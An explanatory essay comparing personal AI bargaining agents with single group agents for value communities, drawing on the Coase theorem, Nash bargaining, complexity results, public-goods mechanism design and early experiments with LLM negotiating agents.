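# Per-person AI agents versus a single group agent for bargaining over shared values

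## What are the two designs, and what would the agents bargain over?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task on someone's behalf without step-by-step instructions. Agents that negotiate well could help people haggle over prices and also settle disputes about what the world should be like, such as how much wilderness to keep, how to treat animals and, further in the future, what to do with the resources of other star systems. Many people often hold the same view on such matters, so whoever designs a bargaining system for them has to decide whom each agent represents.

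One design gives each person a personal agent, an AI system that bargains only for that person and follows their values. The other uses a group agent, a single AI system that bargains for all the members of a value community, meaning people who share a view of what is good and want the world shaped by it, whether or not they have ever organised. The two designs can lead to different deals even when the people and their wishes are the same.

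### An advocate for each person, or a delegate for each community

Seb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* sets out the personal-agent design. Krier leads the Frontier Policy Development team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that governments settle conflicts between neighbours with blunt rules because the people affected cannot easily find each other, state exact terms and lock in a deal. He would give each of them a "personal advocate" to do that work. It would learn from many conversations that, for example, its user tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, and it would pass such preferences on to millions of other agents. In one of his cases, the agent for a family whose child has asthma quotes diesel trucks a high price for entering the street, and a truck's agent works out whether the fee or a detour costs less. In another, a developer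 who wants to put up an ugly building must find the price at which every homeowner would agree to it.

In Krier's scheme, willingness to pay would decide commercial matters such as delivery routes, but each person would have equal voting weight on questions of community values, regardless of wealth. A state would still define property rights, enforce contracts and forbid acts that nobody may bargain over, such as releasing a pathogen. Homeowners can also pool their agents in a bargaining club, and the agents of 10,000 residents can present a factory with one collective price. Those residents form a bloc, a set of people who bargain as one party, but each agent in it still answers to one person.

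The group agent has no such manifesto. The nearest thing is Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (August 2025), an essay on whether people with different moral views could reach a future that each of them would call close to the best possible. When the essay discusses trade, the parties are often whole groups. For example, most of society might hold common-sense ethical views while a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its own utopia while the minority took all the other accessible galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they could want. Forethought expects a great many superintelligent delegates to look for such deals, but does not specify whom each would serve.

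Brian Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) comes closer to the design. He treats each value system as if it were one individual in an economy. Egoists form many small parties because each wants something different, while utilitarians and people who value complexity for its own sake form a few very large ones. He adds that even egoists might band together into "collective-bargaining units", because trading with each human separately would take too many resources.

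### Trade between people who disagree about morality

In either design, the agents would often be engaged in moral trade, an exchange that each side judges an improvement by its own moral values. Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering of farmed animals, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10 percent of his income to such charities, eats meat for convenience and does not think that animals matter morally. Without either changing the other's mind, they agree that she will give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty and he will become a vegetarian. Paul sees a small inconvenience that sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria sees a modest sum that roughly doubles what she achieves for animals.

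People who directly oppose each other can trade too. In Ord's second case, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so both send the money to Oxfam, which they both support. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still each send $1,000 to Oxfam, and he would give the remaining $9,000 to gun control.

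Ord's traders know each other and speak for themselves. With ten thousand vegetarians like Victoria and ten thousand poverty donors like Paul, each vegetarian's agent could look for a donor to trade with, or the vegetarians could send one agent to negotiate with the donors for all of them.

### The Coase theorem and transaction costs

The case for letting people bargain goes back to Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his standard example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and eat the crops. Adding a third steer to a herd of two destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he must pay $3 in damages for the third steer. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that $3 by keeping the third. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than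 $3 on top of his other costs, so the herd is the same size under both laws and only the direction of the payment changes.

Economists later generalised this into the Coase theorem. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will agree on the use of a resource that has the greatest total value to them, whoever held the right at the start. In symbols, two parties who attach values v₁(x) and v₂(x) to a use x will settle on the x that maximises

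v₁(x) + v₂(x).

Coase wrote that the result is "independent of the legal position" when the pricing system works without cost. FindLaw's reference entry describes this as the closest he came to stating a theorem.

He also called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. Somebody has to find the people to deal with, tell them the terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and then inspect whether everyone keeps to it. These are transaction costs. If G is the joint gain from a deal and T the total of these costs, the deal goes ahead only when

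G > T.

Krier is in effect betting that AI will make T tiny. He suggests that what costs $10,000 in legal fees today might cost pennies to compute. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) agree that agents lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but add that they also create new frictions, such as congestion and less transparent prices. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

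Coase described another remedy for expensive bargaining, the firm, which resembles the group agent. A firm replaces many separate bargains between the owners of land, labour and machines with one administrative decision. Similarly, a group agent would bargain with outsiders on behalf of a value community, so its members would no longer do so one by one. But administration also has costs, which Coase expected to be high when a single organisation takes in many diverse activities. A value community whose members want different things would plausibly have the same problem.

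The theorem does not determine who ends up richer, which depends on who starts with which right. Krier accepts that the choice between a right to make noise and a right to quiet is a constitutional one. He also concedes that the initial assignment of rights can change the deal itself. A poor farmer may sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash, and people tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to get it.

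### How bargainers divide the gains

A theory of division needs a baseline. The disagreement point is what each party gets if there is no deal, written d₁ and d₂ for two parties. No party will freely sign anything that leaves it below its own d. John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the best-known account in 1950 of where above that baseline two parties should meet. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, sums up the set-up: there is a set of all the pairs of utilities that the parties could reach by some agreement, and one point in that set is the status quo. (Utility is a number for how well an outcome serves a party's wishes.) The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two gains,

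(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

Using the product of the parties' gains rather than the sum matters because the product is zero if any party gains nothing, even when the sum is large. Nash derived the rule from a few general conditions, including that the parties leave no joint gain unclaimed and that parties in identical positions gain equally.

In Tomasik's numerical example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means losing most wildlife habitats. If they fight for total control, the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning. Each side rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting is worth 80 to the ecologists and 20 to the welfarists. Both can do better by compromising, because the welfarists can start with the animals the ecologists care about least. On the curve of possible compromises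 that Tomasik assumes, the product peaks at about 88 for the ecologists and 34 for the welfarists. Both sides gain, but the stronger side still gets far more of what it wants. Tomasik regards that as unavoidable, because the deal reflects power whether or not it is fair.

Power can also enter through bargaining weights, the exponents in a more general version of the product:

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂.

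A higher w brings a larger share. Anbarci and Sun credit this version to Harsanyi and Selten, who proposed it in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, tied the weights to numbers of bargainers: a party with weight two does as well as if two identical parties sat in its place. There is a simple special case. Let two parties with opposite wishes divide a fixed total R, let every unit be worth the same to them, and let both get nothing without a deal. Party 1 then receives

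R × w₁ / (w₁ + w₂),

so a party with twice the weight of its opponent takes two thirds.

Real agents don't have to follow Nash, and Forethought warns that even bargainers who do will reach different results at different times. Today many people would be content with goods whose appeal fades as they get more of them. Once they are very rich and have those goods, they may still want things whose value to them keeps rising in proportion to resources, which makes them much harder to buy off.

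### One hundred people and one hundred star systems

For example, 100 people might have to decide together what to do with 100 star systems. They belong to two value communities, and in one of them a minority disagrees with the majority about the decision.

| | Want systems left untouched | Want systems settled | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Community B | 0 | 40 | 40 |
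| Everyone | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Each person's utility is the number of systems used as he or she wishes, and everyone gets zero without a deal. Suppose each person has a personal agent and all agents have equal weight, as in Krier's equal-vote mode. If x systems stay untouched, 45 people have utility x and 55 have utility 100 − x. The Nash product multiplies all one hundred gains together:

x^45 × (100 − x)^55.

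It peaks where 45/x = 55/(100 − x), which gives x = 45, so 45 systems stay untouched and 55 are settled. The calculation doesn't use community membership, so A's 15 dissenters count the same as B's members. A majority vote would have settled all 100 systems.

This result depends on the disagreement point being zero. If a failure to agree instead let the settlers grab 20 systems while the struggle ruined the other 80 for everybody, the settlers' disagreement point would rise to 20, the product would become x^45 × (80 − x)^55, and only 36 systems would stay untouched. If a failure to agree left every system alone, the 45 would already have everything they want, and no one could offer them a reason to agree. The bargain therefore depends on what happens by default, which is Krier's question about default rights.

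So far the systems have been a common resource that nobody can use until everyone agrees, just as the developer needs every homeowner's consent. One person can then become a holdout, someone who withholds a needed consent to get a higher price. Suppose instead that each of the 100 people already owns one system and can trade it. Without any negotiation, 45 owners leave theirs untouched and 55 settle theirs. This is the same split as in the earlier deal, but there is nothing left to trade, because any change that pleases one side displeases the other just as much.

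People can gain from trading when they value particular systems differently. Suppose one group prefers untouched systems and values a system with native life as much as two ordinary ones, while settlers value all systems equally. The settlers can then trade two living systems for three ordinary ones. By their own valuations, the first group gives up 3 and receives 4, and the settlers give up 2 and receive 3. Only the owners of those five systems have to agree. Anyone else who refuses to take part keeps what they have and can't block the trade.

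Tomasik describes a similar swap, in which one faction needs planets for their metal and another needs stars for their energy. Forethought expects that even technologically mature societies will still have reasons to trade, because they will differ over location, kinds of resource, timing and risk. It is more doubtful about trade between groups that value every additional unit of resources equally, without limit. Two such groups can gain much from each other only if the same resources can serve both. For example, if one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could build a society with plenty of each.

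### What the words "group agent" leave open

In the group-agent design, one agent for A and one for B replace the hundred personal agents. B's agent is easy to instruct because all 40 members want settlement. For A's agent, someone has to make three choices before it is clear what the agent should do.

Someone has to set the group agent's weight. Each community could count once, or in proportion to its members, or weight could follow power as in Tomasik's account, and the choice would change the number of untouched systems. A's agent also needs a mandate, the rule that turns members' wishes into what the agent asks for. It could press only for what the 45 want or make some allowance for the 15, which determines whether the dissenters get anything from their own agent. The last choice is whether members may leave. If they may, the 15 can take their weight to B or bargain by themselves. Otherwise,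 A's agent represents them even if they object. Personal agents also need a weight, but they need no group mandate, and a person who dislikes a coalition's terms can stay out of it.

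## Can billions of agents reach one agreement?

If everyone on Earth had a personal agent, about 8 billion agents would have to settle their differences. A few hundred group agents would have a much easier time in some respects, but the number of people is only one source of difficulty. The complexity of the issues is another, and it can prevent agreement between two agents as easily as among 8 billion.

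### Pairs, hubs and trees

If each of n agents had to talk to every other, the number of conversations would be

n(n − 1)/2,

which for 8 billion agents is about 3.2 × 10^19. Even if each conversation lasted a thousandth of a second, an agent that held them one after another would need about three months. Group agents would shrink the number enormously. If humanity formed 8,000 communities of a million members each, their agents would make up only about 32 million pairs.

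But an agreement doesn't require every pair of agents to talk. A central hub that exchanges messages with each agent needs one link per person, or 8 billion. If that is too many for one machine, the links can form a tree, in which each node combines the messages of 1,000 nodes below it and sends the result up. Eight billion agents would report to 8 million nodes, which would report to 8,000, then 8, then a single node at the top. A message climbs four levels, and the tree has only about 0.1 percent more links than the hub.

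The group-agent design needs roughly as many links as the per-person design, because every member still has to tell the group agent what they want. It is also a tree, with one large branch per community. The important difference is that a group agent decides what to ask for under its mandate, whereas a node that serves personal agents may only add up numbers.

In the example with 100 people and 100 star systems, the agents can find the Nash bargaining solution by addition. That solution is the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Each agent can therefore send a list of 101 numbers, the logarithms of its person's gain if 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 systems stay untouched. (A gain of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, which rules that outcome out.) Each node adds up the lists it receives, and the top node picks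 the outcome with the largest total, which is 45 untouched systems. Eight billion agents could use the same procedure, and every link would still carry only 101 numbers. The procedure assumes honest reports, but people may have reasons to misreport their gains.

### Calculations that stay fast

Listing every outcome becomes impossible when there are many different resources to divide. Logarithms help here too, because maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising

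w₁ log u₁ + w₂ log u₂ + … + wₙ log uₙ,

where each u is a person's gain and each w is a bargaining weight. If people can split the resources into any fractions, and each person's gain is the sum of what the pieces are worth to them, this is a convex programme. Roughly speaking, it has only one hill, so a computer that keeps moving uphill will reach the top and can't get stuck on a lower peak.

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale published a programme of this kind in 1959 for a market in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for divisible goods. The budgets serve as the bargaining weights. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) states that the solutions of their programme are exactly the divisions with the highest weighted Nash product. *Matching Markets* (2021) includes the result that several divisions may tie for best, but each buyer's utility is the same in all of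 them. This would matter to bargainers because any two computers solving the programme correctly with the same data would give each person the same utility.

The older algorithms become too slow to be practical for very large markets, according to *PDHCG* (2025). Newer ones avoid the most computationally intensive matrix operations and run on GPUs. The largest test in *GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (2026) had 10 million buyers, 4,000 goods and about 400 million valuations. The new solver took 232 seconds on one GPU and 34 seconds on eight. None of the rival solvers could handle that size, and the best of them, a commercial program, needed more than eleven minutes for a million buyers. Eight billion people with as many valuations each would make the problem 800 times larger. If the time grew in proportion, eight GPUs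 would need seven or eight hours, though in practice the data would have to be spread over many more machines.

The buyers in this test had random valuations, and each cared only about their own goods. People who bargain over values also care about what happens to everyone else's share. Maximising the sum of logarithms is still a convex programme in simple cases like this, such as the one with 100 star systems, but the 10-million-buyer test doesn't show how fast a solver would be when everyone cares about every share.

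Goods that can't be split are also much harder to allocate. *Auction Algorithms for Market Equilibrium with Weak Gross Substitute Demands* (2019) describes the usual approach: solve the problem as if the items were divisible, then round the answer. For the standard version of the problem, the best guarantee at the time was a factor of 1.45, so the typical gain (the geometric mean of everyone's gains) might be as low as 69 percent of what the best division would give.

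### Coalitions are harder to count than people

Agents may also want to know which groups of people would do better by making a separate deal. Since each person is either in or out of a coalition, n people have 2^n possible coalitions. For 300 people that is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The number of ways to divide everyone into coalitions grows even faster. Ten people can split up in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion.

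A problem with many possibilities may still be easy to solve if there is a shortcut. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) looked for shortcuts in a simple game. Each pair of players has a number for what the two are worth to each other, and a coalition is worth the sum of the numbers for its pairs. They compare this to several cities dividing the income from the highways that connect them.

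One well-known way to divide the proceeds is the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what they add across every possible order in which the players could join. In this game, each player's share is half the sum of the numbers for the pairs they belong to, so everyone's share can be calculated in about n² steps without going through the orders. For 8 billion people that is 6.4 × 10^19 steps, which would take about a minute on a supercomputer that performed 10^18 operations a second and already had all the numbers in memory. The same machine would need around 10^72 seconds to go through every coalition that could be formed among just 300 people.

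No such shortcut exists for the core, the set of divisions that leave no coalition able to do better by itself. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that telling whether a proposed division lies outside the core, or whether the core is empty, is NP-complete. NP-complete problems have no known method that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The hard part is finding out whether the players can be split into two camps whose links with each other add up to less than zero. If no pair has a negative number, both questions become easy. But negative numbers are plausible where values conflict, because people may have to give something up to join a coalition with their opponents.

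Finding the most valuable division into coalitions is hard in the same game for a similar reason. If all the numbers are positive, everyone should join one big coalition. If some are negative, the task becomes correlation clustering, which is also NP-hard. These results mean that nobody can promise an answer for every large case, although general-purpose solvers often do well on such problems in practice.

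Using group agents greatly reduces the number of coalitions to check. Twenty group agents have about a million possible coalitions, all of which an ordinary computer can check. Personal agents can often reduce the number similarly by treating people who are alike as interchangeable. If all that matters about a coalition of the 100 people is how many members want systems untouched and how many want them settled, there are 46 × 56 = 2,576 cases to check instead of 2^100. Two group agents would have fewer still, but only because they leave out every coalition that crosses community lines, including one between A's 15 dissenters and B.

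### Complicated issues are hard even for two agents

Suppose just two agents divide 30 star systems, and each system goes entirely to one agent. The value of a system may depend on which others the agent gets. For example, two neighbouring systems might be worth more together than apart. Fully describing one agent's preferences then requires a value for every possible non-empty bundle, or 2^30 − 1 values, which is more than a billion.

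Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that even a clever conversation can't, in general, skip most of these numbers. Any procedure that is certain to find the division with the greatest total value requires at least as much communication as a full description of one side's wishes, even if both sides are completely honest.

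An example with two systems, X and Y, gives the idea.

| | X alone | Y alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to side 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Worth to side 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

Every possible division has a total value of 10. Giving X to side 1 and Y to side 2 yields 3 + 7, swapping them yields 4 + 6, and giving both to either side yields 10. If the value of X alone to side 1 rises from 3 to 3.5, the first division becomes the best, but agents who never discussed that number couldn't know this. Any of the other numbers could matter in the same way, and with 30 systems there are more than a billion of them.

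Settling for a merely good deal doesn't help much. Two sides can always secure at least half of the greatest possible value by giving everything to whichever side values the whole collection more. Nisan and Segal showed that guaranteeing any more than half requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. By their formula, this is at least 155 million bits for 30 systems and about 10^29 for 100.

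Adding people is cheap by comparison. In the worst case, everyone except one person reveals all their wishes, so N people dividing L items need at most

(N − 1) × (2^L − 1)

numbers. Doubling the population roughly doubles this limit, and so does adding a single item. Once there are more people than items, the number of people hardly matters for checking that a division is the best one. At most L people can receive anything, so it is enough to announce the L highest valuations for each bundle.

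Using a group agent therefore doesn't avoid the problem. If A and B each send one agent to divide 100 systems, they are the two sides in the theorem, and each agent must also learn what its own members want. The problem also remains when people with moral views care about every system, including those that other people get, because a more general version of the proof covers any choice in which one side's wishes might be the exact opposite of the other's. For example, if each of 30 systems can be either left untouched or settled, there are 2^30 outcomes to compare, and opponents could disagree about all of them. Segal later extended the analysis from maximising total value to a large class of rules for collective choice.

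These are worst cases, and real wishes often have a simpler pattern. Nisan and Segal found that one price per item is enough when the items are substitutes, meaning a higher price for one never makes anyone want less of another. The agents can find those prices with a manageable number of messages. If the items are identical and people care only about how many they get, a very good approximation takes a tiny number of bits. With diminishing returns alone, where each extra item is worth less than it would have been in a smaller bundle, finding the best division can still take exponentially many messages.

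### What a summary keeps and what it loses

The bargain in the running example was easy to calculate because the 100 star systems are interchangeable. Community A reports that 45 members want systems left untouched and 15 want them settled, B reports 0 and 40, and a hub adds these to get totals of 45 and 55. No other fact about the 100 people would change the answer, so a summary by group loses nothing as long as it includes both headcounts.

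A group agent that uses its community's average values can lose a great deal when people care about different features of the systems. For example, half of a community of wilderness lovers might care most about life and value a living system at 2 and an ordinary one at 1. The other half might love barren landscapes and have the opposite values. The members who love life would gain from the earlier swap, in which settlers give two living systems for three ordinary ones. But the group agent values both kinds at 1.5. It calculates that the community would give up 4.5 and receive 3, so it rejects the swap.

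The group agent could avoid this mistake by keeping separate records for the two halves. That works for one disagreement, but each further question can split every subgroup again. Thirty-three yes-or-no questions have about 8.6 billion possible combinations of answers, enough for every person on Earth to have a different one. Opinions tend to cluster, so a real population would have far fewer combinations. How much a group summary can safely leave out depends on how strong the clusters are and whether the questions that divide a community affect the deal.

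Personal agents also have to simplify, because nobody can tell an agent everything they want. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to hand over decisions to agents more readily when their preferences have few dimensions. They compare selling a home with buying one. A seller's agent mostly needs to know how its client trades off price against speed. A buyer may care about the commute, schools, safety, layout, age and resale value, and small errors in what the agent knows about each can add up. By that standard, an agent is well suited to a question such as how many systems to leave untouched, but not to planning a whole society.

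### When messages cost almost nothing

So far each agent has sent only the messages that the procedure requires. Agents may send many more if sending each one takes almost no money or effort. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent has more time than a human negotiator, so it can start early, run many negotiations at once and continue them for months. In one of their examples, an agent begins negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

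Sending more messages may make sense for each person and still be bad for everyone. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers can receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Each applicant gains a little from sending one more application, but the employer has to spend the time reading it. Krier's factory would face the same problem if 10,000 residents' agents each sent it a stream of new offers.

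Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees and limits. Social media sites might charge for each post, and websites might limit how often an agent can send requests. Cloudflare, a company that manages internet traffic, already lets site owners charge AI agents that crawl their pages. Such fees would undo part of the fall in transaction costs that made personal agents attractive. However, a fee no higher than the burden on the recipient should stop the less useful messages first. The residents could also avoid most of the congestion by presenting one collective price, with or without a group agent.

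Central matching is another remedy. In a deferred acceptance procedure, participants on one side make offers in order of preference, and each participant on the other side provisionally keeps the best offer so far, until nobody has offers left to make. The result is stable, meaning that no two participants would both prefer each other to the partners they have. Participants need to rank their options first, which is tedious for people with thousands of choices, but Shahidi and colleagues think that AI agents could do it for them. Each agent would then submit one ranking instead of contacting everybody.

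Communication between agents might also stay difficult because some companies want it to. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, a reply to the chapter, Rothschild argues that platforms could restrict how their agents communicate with agents elsewhere so that customers find it hard to leave. An agent might then easily reach everyone on its own platform but hardly anyone on others.

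### How many agents have researchers tested?

Experiments with negotiating agents built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) are still tiny compared with the scale Krier has in mind. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger experiments, was built at Microsoft and had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. In one setting, each customer's agent had to find a restaurant that offered certain dishes and amenities at a low price. When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result for customers.

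When agents did their own searches and received 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that making a better offer did. Bansal and colleagues suspect that these problems come partly from the models' limits and partly from the design of their market. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may search better, but the results show that access to more partners doesn't automatically lead to better deals.

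*LLM-X* (2026) ran a smaller test, an exchange for personal agents with 5, 9 and 12 participants. Every agent answered every call for proposals, so three calls produced 15, 27 and 36 offers, and the average delay rose from 1–3 milliseconds to 5–7 milliseconds. These delays are trivial, but with 8 billion agents, each call would bring 8 billion offers if every agent answered. An exchange of that size would need a way to decide which agents receive each call.

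The rules agents interact under seem to matter as well as their number. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) concludes from its experiments that agents need a designed matching procedure to prevent market failure. The agents came closest to the intended result under strategy-proof rules, which give nobody a reason to misstate their preferences. But some rules may have been too complicated for the models to follow, and real markets may have far more agents than the experiments did.

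## Does cheap bargaining end holdouts and free riding?

Two owners can swap star systems without anyone else's consent, and cheap agents make such deals easy. Projects that need everyone's consent or everyone's money are harder, because an agent that serves its principal well may have a reason to misreport what its principal wants. *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) describes how people who gain from a change understate their gains to pay less, while people who lose exaggerate their losses to collect more. Those who understate are free riders, who enjoy a good that others pay for, and those who exaggerate are holdouts.

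Suppose the 100 people, who each own one star system, could build an archive of all life on Earth. Building it would use resources worth 40 systems, or 0.4 per person. Each person values the archive's existence at somewhere between 0 and 1 system, with every value equally likely and unrelated to anyone else's, and only that person's agent knows the figure. With an average of 0.5, the archive should be worth about 50 systems to the group, ten more than it takes to build. Once it exists, everyone who values it benefits, whether or not they contributed.

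### A veto for everyone

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied groups that must agree unanimously before a project can go ahead. Each person privately knows what they would gain or lose, one person's value gives no information about another's, and no outsider contributes money. They proved that, under very mild further conditions, the chance that the group agrees to a project worth doing goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everybody knows from the start that the project is worth doing. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, reached a similar result for people who seek compensation from a polluter.

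The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules, and it already assumes that messages cost nothing. Faster agents therefore can't escape it.

Suppose a person values the archive at 0.8, and a scheme asks everyone for their value, builds the archive if the total is high enough, and charges more to those who report more. If this person reports 0 instead, they pay less, but the archive becomes less likely. That risk is serious in a group of two, but in a group of a million one report almost never changes the decision, so lying saves money and barely affects whether the archive is built. The scheme can keep this person honest only by charging them almost the same as someone who reports 0. But a person who really values the archive at 0 has a veto and won't pay anything, so the scheme collects almost nothing from anybody.

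The standard condition in Norman (2002), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions*, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Any discount for people who report a value v also has to go to everyone with a higher value, because they could claim to have v. In the example, a share 1 − v of the group has a higher value, so a person with value v adds at most

v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1

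to what the scheme can collect. To cover 0.4 a head, the average of 2v − 1 must be at least 0.4 in the cases where the archive goes ahead, which means an average value of at least 0.7. Two people will quite often both have high values. The average of a hundred values almost never strays that far from 0.5.

| People | Chance that the archive is worth its cost | Best chance of building it under any voluntary scheme |
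|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 10 | 86% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | less than one in a billion |

These figures assume that the cost per person stays at 0.4 however many people there are, and Norman points out that the result is sensitive to this assumption. If one archive costs 40 systems in total and 8 billion people share the cost, each owes a tiny amount. As the population grows, that amount shrinks faster than the chance that one person's report matters. If nobody dislikes the project, a voluntary scheme can come close to the efficient decision. The theorem is a serious obstacle for projects whose cost grows with the population, such as changing how everybody uses their own land or their own galaxy.

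### A compulsory levy

A levy of 0.4 on everyone would pay for the archive. About 60 people value it at more than 0.4 and gain 0.3 on average. The other 40 lose 0.2 on average, and some of them don't care about the archive at all.

A levy also makes it easier to learn what people want. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig 2021) shows that if nobody can opt out and everyone pays an equal share, a very large population can reach the efficient decision, because no single report changes the outcome or the reporter's bill. But many people lying together can still change the outcome. Hellwig notes that in a related model, only rules equivalent to a series of yes-or-no votes are safe against coordinated lies. Since agents make it easy for like-minded people to coordinate, an ordinary vote on the levy might work better than calculating the decision from reported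 values.

Lehrer and Neeman found that large groups generally face this choice between coercion and inaction. In their model, people may know a lot about their neighbours' wishes but little about those of distant strangers, and the bargaining rules treat everyone alike. As the group grows, either the outcome approaches the status quo or some people end up worse off against their will.

Lehrer and Neeman's real-world example is American oil. Several owners often drill into the same field, and they would do better to "unitise" it, or run it as one unit. Lehrer and Neeman cite figures showing that as late as 1975, more than a century after the first American oil discovery, as many as 60 percent of fields in Oklahoma and 80 percent in Texas were not completely unitised, despite general agreement that unitisation was efficient. Ordinary legal and negotiating costs may explain part of the delay,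 and AI could reduce those. But uncertainty about each party's costs and benefits also slowed agreement, according to the case studies they draw on.

### Can agents make people honest?

One possible remedy uses the fact that people's values are often related. Someone who cares about the archive probably expects others to care too. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, explains the method with two people who each value a good at either 0 or 1, and who each think the other has a two-thirds chance of being like them. Anyone who claims a value of 0 could have to accept a bet in which they receive 1 if the other person also reports 0, and pay 2 if the other person reports 1. An honest person with value 0 expects to break even:

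2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2 = 0.

A liar with value 1 thinks the other person probably has value 1 as well, and so expects to lose:

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 2 = −1.

Bets like this can reveal people's values at no cost, so a scheme can then charge them accordingly. But weaker correlations require larger bets. If each person thought the other person had only a 51 percent chance of being like them, the same deterrent would take a prize of 24.5 and a penalty of 25.5, and few people would risk that much over an archive.

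The method also fails if two people can hold the same beliefs but want different things. Neeman adds a type of person who doesn't value the good but knows that others probably do. The bets can't distinguish this person from someone who values the good and lies about it, so free riding returns. As the group grows, the chance of a voluntary agreement again falls to zero, even though people's values are highly correlated. People like the one Neeman adds seem common, since it's easy to know that a cause is popular without caring about it.

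Pesendorfer (1998) is more optimistic in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*. He considers a polluting plant whose neighbours' views depend partly on a shared cause, such as new scientific findings about the harm. In his model, a large group can reach the efficient decision even if nobody ever has to pay in. In one scheme, people who report high harm get money only when everyone reports high harm. Someone who suffers little harm thinks this very unlikely, so they have little reason to lie. But people who suffer high harm would usually get nothing, with a small chance of an enormous payment. They would have to be indifferent to risk, and a government would have to absorb large swings in its budget.

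Requiring the budget to balance only on average, as the figures in the table already do, doesn't help if people's values are unrelated to one another. Norman notes that any scheme that breaks even on average can be converted into one that makes the same decisions and breaks even every time, so access to a lender doesn't help. An outsider who covered the deficit would solve the problem, as Hellwig says, but in a large group that outsider would have to pay almost the whole cost of the archive.

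Excluding people who don't pay works better for some goods than for others. Norman shows that when exclusion is possible, a fixed fee is close to the best voluntary scheme in a large group, and people have no reason to lie about whether they would pay it. If the archive were worth something only to visitors, a fee of f would attract a share 1 − f of the population and raise f(1 − f) per person. This is at most 0.25, at a fee of 0.5, which is less than the 0.4 needed. If the archive cost 0.2 per person, a fee of about 0.28 would cover it, but 28 percent of people would stay away even though admitting them would cost nothing. A fee also can't exclude people who benefit just from knowing that the archive exists.

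Personal agents might be able to prove what their principals want, a possibility missing from older bargaining theory. Krier suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. An agent could perhaps prove that its reported value follows from a year of conversations with its principal. That would stop the agent from lying, but the person could still have spent the year pretending not to care, since everyone would know in advance that the record might cost them money.

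### Staying out of the talks

Even perfect knowledge of everyone's values wouldn't end free riding. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that a bargain is truly voluntary only if people can first decide whether to take part. In their model, each person makes that decision separately, and those who take part then bargain without friction. The results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, depending on the case.

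Suppose all 100 people are known to value the archive at 0.5 systems each. At least 80 must join for its combined value to them to reach 40 systems. Anyone who expects 80 others to join does better by not joining and getting the archive for free. If exactly 80 people join, each is needed, but each pays 0.5 and gains nothing. With slightly different numbers, the participants might keep a small gain, but under an equal split it would always be less than one eightieth of what the archive is worth to each of them.

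Dixit and Olson find that even very small transaction costs undo the efficient result. AI may reduce those costs to pennies, but they must still be smaller than one participant's gain, which may also be tiny. Dixit and Olson also outline a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency.

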